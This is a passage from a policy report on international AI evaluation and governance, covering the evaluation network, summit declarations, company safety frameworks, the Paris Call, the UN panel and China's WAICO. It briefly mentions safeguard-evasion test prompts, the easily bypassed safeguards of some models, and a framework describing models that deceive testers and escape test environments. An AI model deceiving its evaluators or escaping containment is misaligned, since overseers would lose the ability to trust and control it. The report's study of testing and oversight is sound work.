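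The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, at a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new emphasis as a response to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American bodies had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

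The change made the Network easier for the Trump administration to support, since a government that opposes regulation can still want accurate measurements. The change also gave members less reason to discuss which results should worry them. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science, and that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of its own efforts.

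In February, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what the members agreed on and what they had yet to settle. In July they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated evaluations of large language models and is mainly for testers outside the company that made the model. It explains how to choose a benchmark for a given purpose, how to draw out a model's full ability, which logs to keep and how to find errors in a test.

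The guidance builds on a document by America's NIST, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States therefore has considerable influence over the text, even though Britain coordinates the group. The guidance does not yet cover the most serious tests, Zero Energy and the sandbox experiments. These concern agents, which take many actions over hours, and the members have left agents for the next round.

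Several members published separate advice. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole product, with its tools and filters, rather than the model alone. France's institute suggested first identifying the decision a test will inform and which results would change it, so that a small team does not waste scarce access. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test data on weapons.

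### What the joint tests showed

In the Network's first joint test, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented claims about a text it was given. Anyone could download the model, so the institutes did not have to share privileged access.

Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025, also with open-weight models. Participants gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around safeguards. An AI model graded the answers, and people checked them.

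Safeguards held up differently across languages and types of harm. Some of this variation came from the models, which were trained on far more English than Telugu, but some could come from the test. A literal translation may turn a plainly criminal request into an odd but harmless one, and the automated grader was less reliable in some languages than in others. An institute that looked only at the final scores could judge a model safe when the test was badly translated. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture, better-tested instructions for the automated grader and clearer rules for human graders.

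The third exercise, in July 2025, moved to agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattack. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and UK AISI led the work on cyberattack. The participants focused on problems with testing methods rather than on ranking the models. A small difference at the start, such as a missing software tool, can change every later step an agent takes, so two institutes may test different things without noticing.

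English-language tests by experienced teams have similar problems, as CAISI's lower-than-usual scores on SWE-Bench Verified show. Even UK AISI's comparison of models on "The Last Ones" has more evidence for some models than others, because it ran some ten times with up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) but others only five times at that length. This is why the Network's guidance asks evaluators to pay attention to the settings and scoring criteria they use.

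### What mutual recognition would require

Mutual recognition means that one government accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test, as some governments do for telecoms equipment. The Network has not set up such a scheme for AI. To do so, two governments would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. They identify the exact model. A developer may change it after the test, so both governments need a way to confirm that the released version is the one the tester had, and whether its safeguards were on.
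2. They agree on the tasks and settings, including the computing budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring. Some tasks have to stay secret, so the two testing bodies need a secure way to exchange them.
3. They show that their laboratories get the same answer. Both test one model separately, and their scores have to fall within an agreed margin.
4. They obtain permission to share results. The developer's agreement with each testing body has to allow this, and secrecy laws may forbid it for nuclear weapons and some cyber tests.
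5. They decide what a result will do. They could adopt a common threshold, or each could apply its own threshold to the same measurement.
6. They agree when recognition ends, for example after a major update to the model or if one laboratory's work deteriorates.

The third step is hard because a model's performance varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose its true success rate is 30%, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones". If two perfectly matched laboratories each make *n* attempts, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / *n*). With ten attempts each, that is about 20 percentage points, so their scores could differ by 40 points through luck alone. To keep the difference within 10 points 95% of the time, each laboratory needs about 160 attempts. At $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, this would cost each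 laboratory about $27,000.

UK AISI could afford that many times over, and so could CAISI. Getting access to the model would be harder, because every participating laboratory would need it, preferably before its release. Developers that trust Britain and the United States with an unreleased model may not want to send it to eight more governments. A compromise would be to check the laboratories against each other on open-weight models and then let one of them test the unreleased model for all. The other governments would have to rely on that laboratory's competence and honesty, but they would have evidence of its competence.

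The fifth step is the main political obstacle. In trade, mutual recognition is valuable because it spares manufacturers a second compulsory test. Neither Britain nor the United States requires tests of frontier models, so there is no requirement that a foreign result could satisfy. For now, an agreement between them could only save effort. Mutual recognition would matter more to the European Union, whose law imposes duties on developers.

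China could in principle join such a scheme without joining the Network, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory has called for exploring the idea. The two sides could begin by each testing an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 and comparing the results, so no one would have to export an unreleased model.

### Whether the cooperation can outlast political disagreement

Supporters of technical cooperation can point to its durability. The British and American institutes signed their agreement under Joe Biden and kept producing joint work after Trump returned and both bodies changed their names. They published their assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026, six weeks after the export order against Anthropic. The United States remained a member of the Network, which completed its first guidance the same month. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the British institute with keeping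 the country in touch with the United States and China, but describes its path as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

The work that survived has changed, though. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested unreleased American models and published the results. Their joint publication in 2026 covered a Chinese model that was already publicly available and concluded that American models were ahead, a finding CAISI had no reason to oppose. The institutes have not faced a harder test, such as defying the White House and an American developer to publish a joint finding that the developer's new model is too dangerous to release.

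Politics threatens access to models much more than it threatens testing methods. If the United States left the Network, the other members would keep the guidance and UK AISI's open-source testing software, and they could still test open-weight models. They would lose early access to the strongest closed models, where dangerous abilities are likely to appear first. Based on the lag that UK AISI measured for cyber skills, a country that could test only open models would learn of a new danger about half a year late.

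This dependence on developers already affects British law. Reynolds argued against mandatory testing because it might lose the country access to foreign technology, so the need to stay on good terms with developers is now an argument against the powers that would make testers' access to models less dependent on goodwill. He may be right about the risk, since a company facing a burdensome British test might skip a market of Britain's size or launch there late. Britain would have a stronger bargaining position if other countries imposed the same test, because a developer could not realistically skip all of those markets.

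## The summit declarations and the Paris Call

Many countries would have to agree on a test before they could all impose it on developers. Governments have sought agreement at four AI summits since 2023, but the summit declarations are not binding. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify the risks together and build national policies around them. China did not join the separate agreement on pre-release testing, which had more practical effect because it helped UK AISI get access to American models.

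South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign. Governments were supposed to develop their proposals in time for the next summit, which produced no agreed thresholds. Also in Seoul, sixteen companies made separate safety commitments, and a smaller group of governments agreed to the cooperation that became the Network.

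The political mood had changed by the time of the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt largely with access, work and energy use, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

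The United States and Britain rejoined the signatories at India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which concerned the spread of AI's benefits and contained voluntary measures. Companies promised to share aggregate data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. Indian conglomerates announced data-centre investments worth about $200 billion. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

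More governments therefore signed as the declarations placed fewer demands on frontier developers. Safety advocates may see this as a retreat, but newer participants without a frontier developer cannot decide whether a model is released, and may care more about whether their hospitals and schools can use one. The wider membership also makes it harder to return to the Bletchley agenda, because a declaration on dangerous capabilities would now have to interest dozens of governments that joined for other reasons.

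### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which has continued even though later summits put less emphasis on safety. The British government commissioned the report on behalf of the countries that attended, and UK AISI houses its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris, and the second in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi.

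Bengio's team of independent experts drafts the text. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts, as do outside reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers have the final say, so a government can object to a finding but cannot veto it. This protects the science, and it also lets a government back the report, which makes no policy recommendations, without accepting any policy based on it.

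China, the European Union and the United Nations have nominees on the panel for the 2026 edition. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine, though American scientists still contributed to the second.

The 2026 edition describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, or a benchmark may cover only a small part of a real task. Developers also keep much of the relevant information to themselves. The edition describes a dilemma for governments, which may adopt ineffective measures if they act before the evidence is in and may leave people exposed if they wait. A common international test would not close the evaluation gap by itself, because several governments could agree on a score that predicts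 little.

### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul company commitments are the easiest summit promises to check, because each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what the company would do as a model approached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

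Four more companies joined the original sixteen after the summit, making twenty. METR, an American evaluation group, counted twelve published frameworks in 2025:

| Home of the company | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
| China | none | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| Elsewhere | Cohere, G42, Naver | Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute |

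That is 60% of all signatories, and ten of the original sixteen. The rate was much higher among the companies with the strongest models, since every leading American developer published something. Some of those without a framework, such as IBM, could argue that they were not building frontier models. That argument is weaker for Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which went on to release GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments.

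Publication is also a lenient test of compliance. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for replacing it, and published the full version in August 2025. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That may be sensible for one company, but if every company did the same, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them.

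Nobody has the job of ruling on whether a commitment has been broken. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit, because it had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published safety information only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the dispute ended there.

Several companies published their first frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the promised deadline mattered even without a penalty. A California law that took effect in January 2026 then required the largest developers to publish a framework. Lawmakers could require this more easily because most of those companies had already written one.

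### A coalition led by Washington

In June 2026 the heads of two leading AI developers called for a much smaller, US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind made the proposal on 17 June at a closed-door lunch for technology executives and leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which relied on anonymous accounts given to CNBC, Amodei wanted members to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. Members would also work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

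Sam Altman of OpenAI described something closer to a scientific body, an international forum that would set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. This could conflict with a security alliance, which gives its members privileged access and keeps rivals out, because a testing standard becomes more useful as more countries accept it, particularly if one of those countries makes the leading open-weight models.

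Trump and his senior officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate standards at the lunch, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could take the lead. In a joint statement, the G7 leaders promised closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities, and they also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). Allies could use this access to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

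The timing was awkward because the allies were considering a club whose leader had locked them out only five days earlier with the export order against Anthropic. A researcher at a Brussels think tank said countries could become extremely vulnerable if they lost access to advanced models (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Carney said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". His government had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big AI companies.

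According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, the lunch produced no binding commitments. By early December the proposal had not become an organisation with members and rules. Washington took up parts of it separately. It signed an accord with six American companies in September. Britain said the same month that it was building an AI defence partnership with the United States, Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'*. But Washington also opened a dialogue with China, which the coalition was supposed to exclude.

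### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought about 50 leaders, executives and researchers together at the Élysée Palace and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It returned to the subject of the Bletchley summit, AI safety, but this time companies and governments signed the same text.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the heads of six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the ten companies it lists, along with Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The list remained open, and the version posted the next day in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan,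 Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's account of the meeting, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), does not mention a British signature.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part for the United States but did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, so the declaration covers two of the three leading American developers, but not the government that can order them to withhold a model.

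The strength of the commitments varies with the subject:

| Subject | What the signatories agreed | What they remain free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Decide that a test is not appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to stop models "within their control", including during training and internal use | Release open weights, which they cannot then shut down |
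| Test results | All will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Decide what is sensitive |
| Incident alerts | All "recognize the value" of common incident categories and timely warnings | Send no warning |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for raising concerns | Choose when to set them up |

The shutdown promise goes furthest because it applies to models that a company is still training or using only internally, which neither the American executive order nor China's filing system clearly covers. But it is only a promise to have a shutdown switch, and the declaration doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must use it.

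The signatories add a second qualification on outside testing, that evaluation should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already works with UK AISI could meet this without changing anything. The signatories also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this has little effect in a country whose authorities have set no standards for frontier models.

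The signatories are most cautious about incident alerts. They call rapid alert systems essential but agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover. They have in mind a broader range of information than the US–China channel covers, including AI control incidents and early signs of serious harm. This information would pass between companies as well as between governments. Including developers could close a gap that the US–China arrangement leaves open.

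Official copies of the declaration differ on verification, which means checking that others are doing what they say. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy leaves the word out. Neither copy contains a verification procedure.

### The dispute over the Paris Call

In support of the declaration, Macron argued that AI already poses real risks to collective security and that no one can manage them alone. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists his priorities as independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of serious incident alerts, and accountability for developers. The signatories also argue that clear and predictable rules would help businesses adopt AI. Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", which was an overstatement, given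 that Bessent was there.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, replied that the Paris Call lacks the means to make signatories comply. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no deadlines, no common limit on risk, and no penalty for signatories that ignore it. Even the voluntary White House accord now has deadlines. The Seoul commitments had one too, so anyone could count the companies that missed it, but that won't be possible for most of the Paris promises.

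Critics of this kind want governments to agree on limits. In September CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement (AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026)). AI Safety Connect nevertheless endorsed the Paris Call two months later. Its choice is defensible if the declaration is a first step. The signatories also promised a repository of comparable test results, which would give governments better evidence for choosing a limit. If nobody builds it within a year or so, CeSIA's view will look right.

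### More pledges and the G20

Governments and companies have been signing AI pledges faster than they can carry them out. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Google and Nvidia had not signed the Paris Call. A company can choose the wording it likes best and still appear to support international cooperation.

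Britain hopes to bring some of this together in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents promptly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should stay out of the hands of bad actors. According to the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026), UK AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December.

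The G20 has the members that the Paris Call lacks, but its agreements normally need consensus, and Trump rejects global AI rules. Days after Burnham called for independent checks on developers, his own business secretary rejected a law that would require them.

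## The United Nations panel and China's proposed world AI organisation

The United Nations General Assembly can act by majority, with one vote for each of its 193 members, whereas a single government can block an agreement at the G20. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI over American opposition. In July, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create a separate body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Many countries without a frontier AI developer support one or both bodies, but neither is responsible for testing models.

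### From the Global Digital Compact to the panel

A UN roadmap on digital cooperation proposed an expert advisory body on AI in 2020, and Secretary-General António Guterres set one up in October 2023. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. It did not recommend an international AI agency, though the body's members thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

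Governments took up both recommendations in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, then spent most of a year negotiating the details. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution passed without a vote because no country, including the United States, asked for one.

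The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

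The panel's main product is an annual report, written for the Global Dialogue, that summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The resolution requires this report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe how likely a danger is but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The panel may also write shorter briefs on particular subjects, and its co-chairs can report to the General Assembly up to twice a year.

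Two other limits matter for frontier risk. The panel is not allowed to cover military AI, although a model that can break into a company network could also break into an army's. Under the resolution, the UN Secretariat must also support the panel within its existing resources, which may pay for meetings and drafting but probably not for a testing laboratory.

More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places. When Guterres presented his list in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

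The list included two Americans, both university researchers, and two Chinese members, one of them Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. It also included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The two projects cover similar ground, and the UN panel mainly adds a mandate from the General Assembly. That mandate makes it hard for governments to claim they had no part in commissioning the panel's work, as some can with Bengio's report.

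### The first Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in early July 2026, alongside the UN's annual AI for Good conference. Resolution 79/325 opened it to companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments. Participants could exchange views but not adopt rules. The co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not have to endorse line by line. In late November Guterres was still urging countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate it, so participants in Geneva had evidently not settled either.

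Many developing countries come to these meetings worried mainly about being left without computing power, skilled people and models that work in their languages. They may see a long session on models escaping human control as a distraction, while a government that has read UK AISI's cyber results may think the same of a session on places on training courses.

Supporters of a larger UN role also disagree about which dangers to discuss. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, predicts that proposals based on loss of control will gain little support in China's AI community, and that proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons have a better chance. Chinese views may already be changing, since TC260's framework in September described models that deceive testers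 and escape from test environments.

There is also disagreement over who should take part. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, argues that China favours the UN processes that governments control over those that give civil society and companies a full role. His comments appear in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak think tank. Participation matters for testing because companies have the models and independent researchers find many of the flaws, so a forum of diplomats alone would have to learn about both second-hand.

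### The American objections

The Trump administration opposes UN oversight of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He took the same position at the New Delhi summit. Before the February vote, Lauren Lovelace of the US mission to the UN said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

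This exaggerates the panel's power. Its forty scientists write an annual summary and may not recommend policies, so they cannot control anything centrally. But the administration could reply that a scientific body is often the first step towards rules, and Guterres lent this some support in November. He told the Security Council that countries must use the panel and the dialogue to agree on baselines for frontier systems and the safeguards their risks demand, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

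Practical concerns also support the American position. The UN works slowly, and a negotiated rule could be out of date before it took effect. Some member governments would like to use AI rules to control speech, and others would like to slow American companies down. An international body that tested AI models would also hold secrets about how to attack computer systems, which the United States would not want to share with Russia or China.

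None of this resolves the complaint of countries that have no frontier developer. Attackers can use an American or Chinese model against these countries' hospitals and banks, but their governments have no say in whether it is released and usually cannot see the results of pre-release tests. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley made part of this case in November, when Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety. She wanted all countries to be free to develop, test and use AI as they chose, and said participants favoured an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

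The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Caribbean testers could also use such a pool for safety checks, running an open-weight model to see for themselves how it behaves in local languages or against the software their governments use.

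Washington objects to an international body having power over its developers, but much of what small states ask for, such as computing power, training and warnings about incidents, would not require such power. The sharpest disagreement is over independent oversight, which the Bridgetown participants and Guterres want and the Trump administration has rejected.

### Guterres's one-year deadline

At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to set up independent, credible oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports his suggestion that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that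 countries could learn from one another. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts his call with the accord that Trump and American executives signed in September, which relied mainly on self-regulation.

The next day he argued in the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. In aviation, countries agree on international safety standards, but national authorities certify each aircraft design and can ground it. A similar arrangement for AI would need national regulators that can hold back a model, and the United States has no such regulator for frontier models. An international baseline would give American officials a standard to measure models against, but no new power to act on the results.

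To meet the deadline, governments would need to agree on a framework by late November 2027. The UN's record on this subject suggests that would be very fast. Governments took 11 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the resolution that created the panel, almost six more to appoint its members, and another five to hold the first dialogue. They needed about 21 months to set up two bodies with no power over anyone. A framework with a testing regime would be harder to negotiate, and Guterres is asking for it in about half the time.

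The General Assembly would probably first need to pass another resolution to start negotiations and set their scope, because the Global Dialogue does not negotiate rules. Governments would have two natural opportunities for this work in 2027. The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York that year, and its co-chairs are due to consult governments about "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly is then due to review the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September, which would leave about two months before Guterres's deadline.

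Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*. His successor would then have to decide whether to put political effort into meeting a deadline that Guterres set.

Governments would then have to choose the legal form of the framework, and each option has a serious weakness:

- A General Assembly resolution could pass despite an American vote against it, as the panel's membership did. But it would be a recommendation, which developers and their governments could ignore.
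- A treaty could create real duties, but only for the states that ratify it. Without the United States, it would leave out the companies with the strongest models.
- The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. The United States and China each have a veto there.

Independent oversight would also need funding. The United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, at 22%, and would have little reason to pay for inspectors it does not want. A group of willing states could fund an evaluation body, but that would not give them access to models to test. Britain's £66 million a year for UK AISI gives some idea of the cost.

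Governments could achieve a more modest result by November 2027 by adopting a common incident report form and a list of the minimum information a test report should contain, perhaps based on the Network's guidance. The United States helped write that guidance, so it would have less reason to object to the content, though it might still object to the UN adopting it. These measures would satisfy part of Guterres's call, but not the part about independent oversight.

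### China's organisation in Shanghai

China supports the UN's role in AI governance and has also set up its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). The same day, the conference issued an action plan that described AI as an "international public good" (Xinhua, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In June 2026 officials in Beijing were still inviting countries to join (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). No country publicly said it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026 (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

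Twenty-nine countries signed that day, with Guterres in the audience. More followed, including five at a meeting with China's assistant foreign minister on 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by a European standards project in China, lists 37 members:

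| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
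| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. According to a Chinese estimate quoted by SESEC, the members account for nearly half of the world's land and population, although China itself makes up a large part of that. No major Western democracy has signed, and neither has India. China is the only member with AI developers near the frontier.

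WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Under its founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat handles administration. The Council can set up working groups and admit other states and international organisations as observers. Any country may join. The organisation's permanent seat is Shanghai (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

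The organisation does not yet appear to be operating. A country that signs an agreement like this usually has to ratify it before it is bound. China became the first member to ratify on 6 November 2026, when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved the agreement, according to Beijing Daily. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China would continue working to get the organisation running (Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026)).

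### Sharing technology or testing it

According to SESEC's summary, WAICO's founding agreement gives it three priorities. The first is to build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with suppliers and to encourage open-source projects. The third is to support the UN's work on AI and development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together. Neither account mentions evaluating models.

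President Xi Jinping's promises at the July conference fit this pattern. China will provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, set up cooperation centres with regional groups and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine. That is about 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world. The announced plans do not mention training people to evaluate models, though even a small share of the places could help countries that now have no testers.

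Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks people have been too quick to treat WAICO as a body that sets norms. She sees it so far mostly as a grouping of AI projects that China already runs with individual countries, and says little is known about its funding or how it will work. In her account, WAICO treats AI safety largely as a matter of distributing capabilities to countries that lack them. The British and American testing bodies have a very different idea of safety and worry about dangerous capabilities spreading.

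WAICO could still take up testing without changing its agreement. Safe and trustworthy AI is among its stated aims, and its Council can create a working group on evaluation whenever the members want one. They have good reason to, because many will rely on Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap. CAISI and Anthropic's researchers both found that the safeguards of Z.ai's recent models were easy to get around. Blablová says WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese open-weight models. The obstacle is that an honest test might embarrass companies from China, which hosts the organisation.

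### Wider participation or Chinese influence

Supporters see WAICO as a way to give developing countries a voice. CISS, the Tsinghua centre that has also proposed ways to run the US–China incident channel, argues in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) that WAICO strengthens the representation of the Global South. The Turkish think tank ANKASAM argues in *China’s WAICO Initiative* that the organisation could develop from one-way help into a platform with many contributors as its membership grows. Developing countries had been left out of most of the arrangements that matter for frontier AI. The Network, for example, has only one African member and no Latin American members, and executives proposed the US-led coalition to seven rich democracies.

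American policy has also made the Chinese offer more attractive. The June export order against Anthropic may have pushed foreign leaders and companies to consider Chinese open models, which Washington cannot switch off (Asia Society). Blablová argues that changes in American rules can make China look like the more predictable partner.

Critics doubt that China would build such an organisation mainly for others' benefit. Caster calls it a parallel institution that could normalise Beijing's approach to AI governance, including its view that each state may control information as it likes. He argues that WAICO would spread this approach by training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, and that it could succeed without replacing any existing body. Serbia's membership particularly worries him because it gives the organisation some European legitimacy. He also warned about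 further European members, and Georgia, like Serbia a candidate for EU membership, signed around the same time or later.

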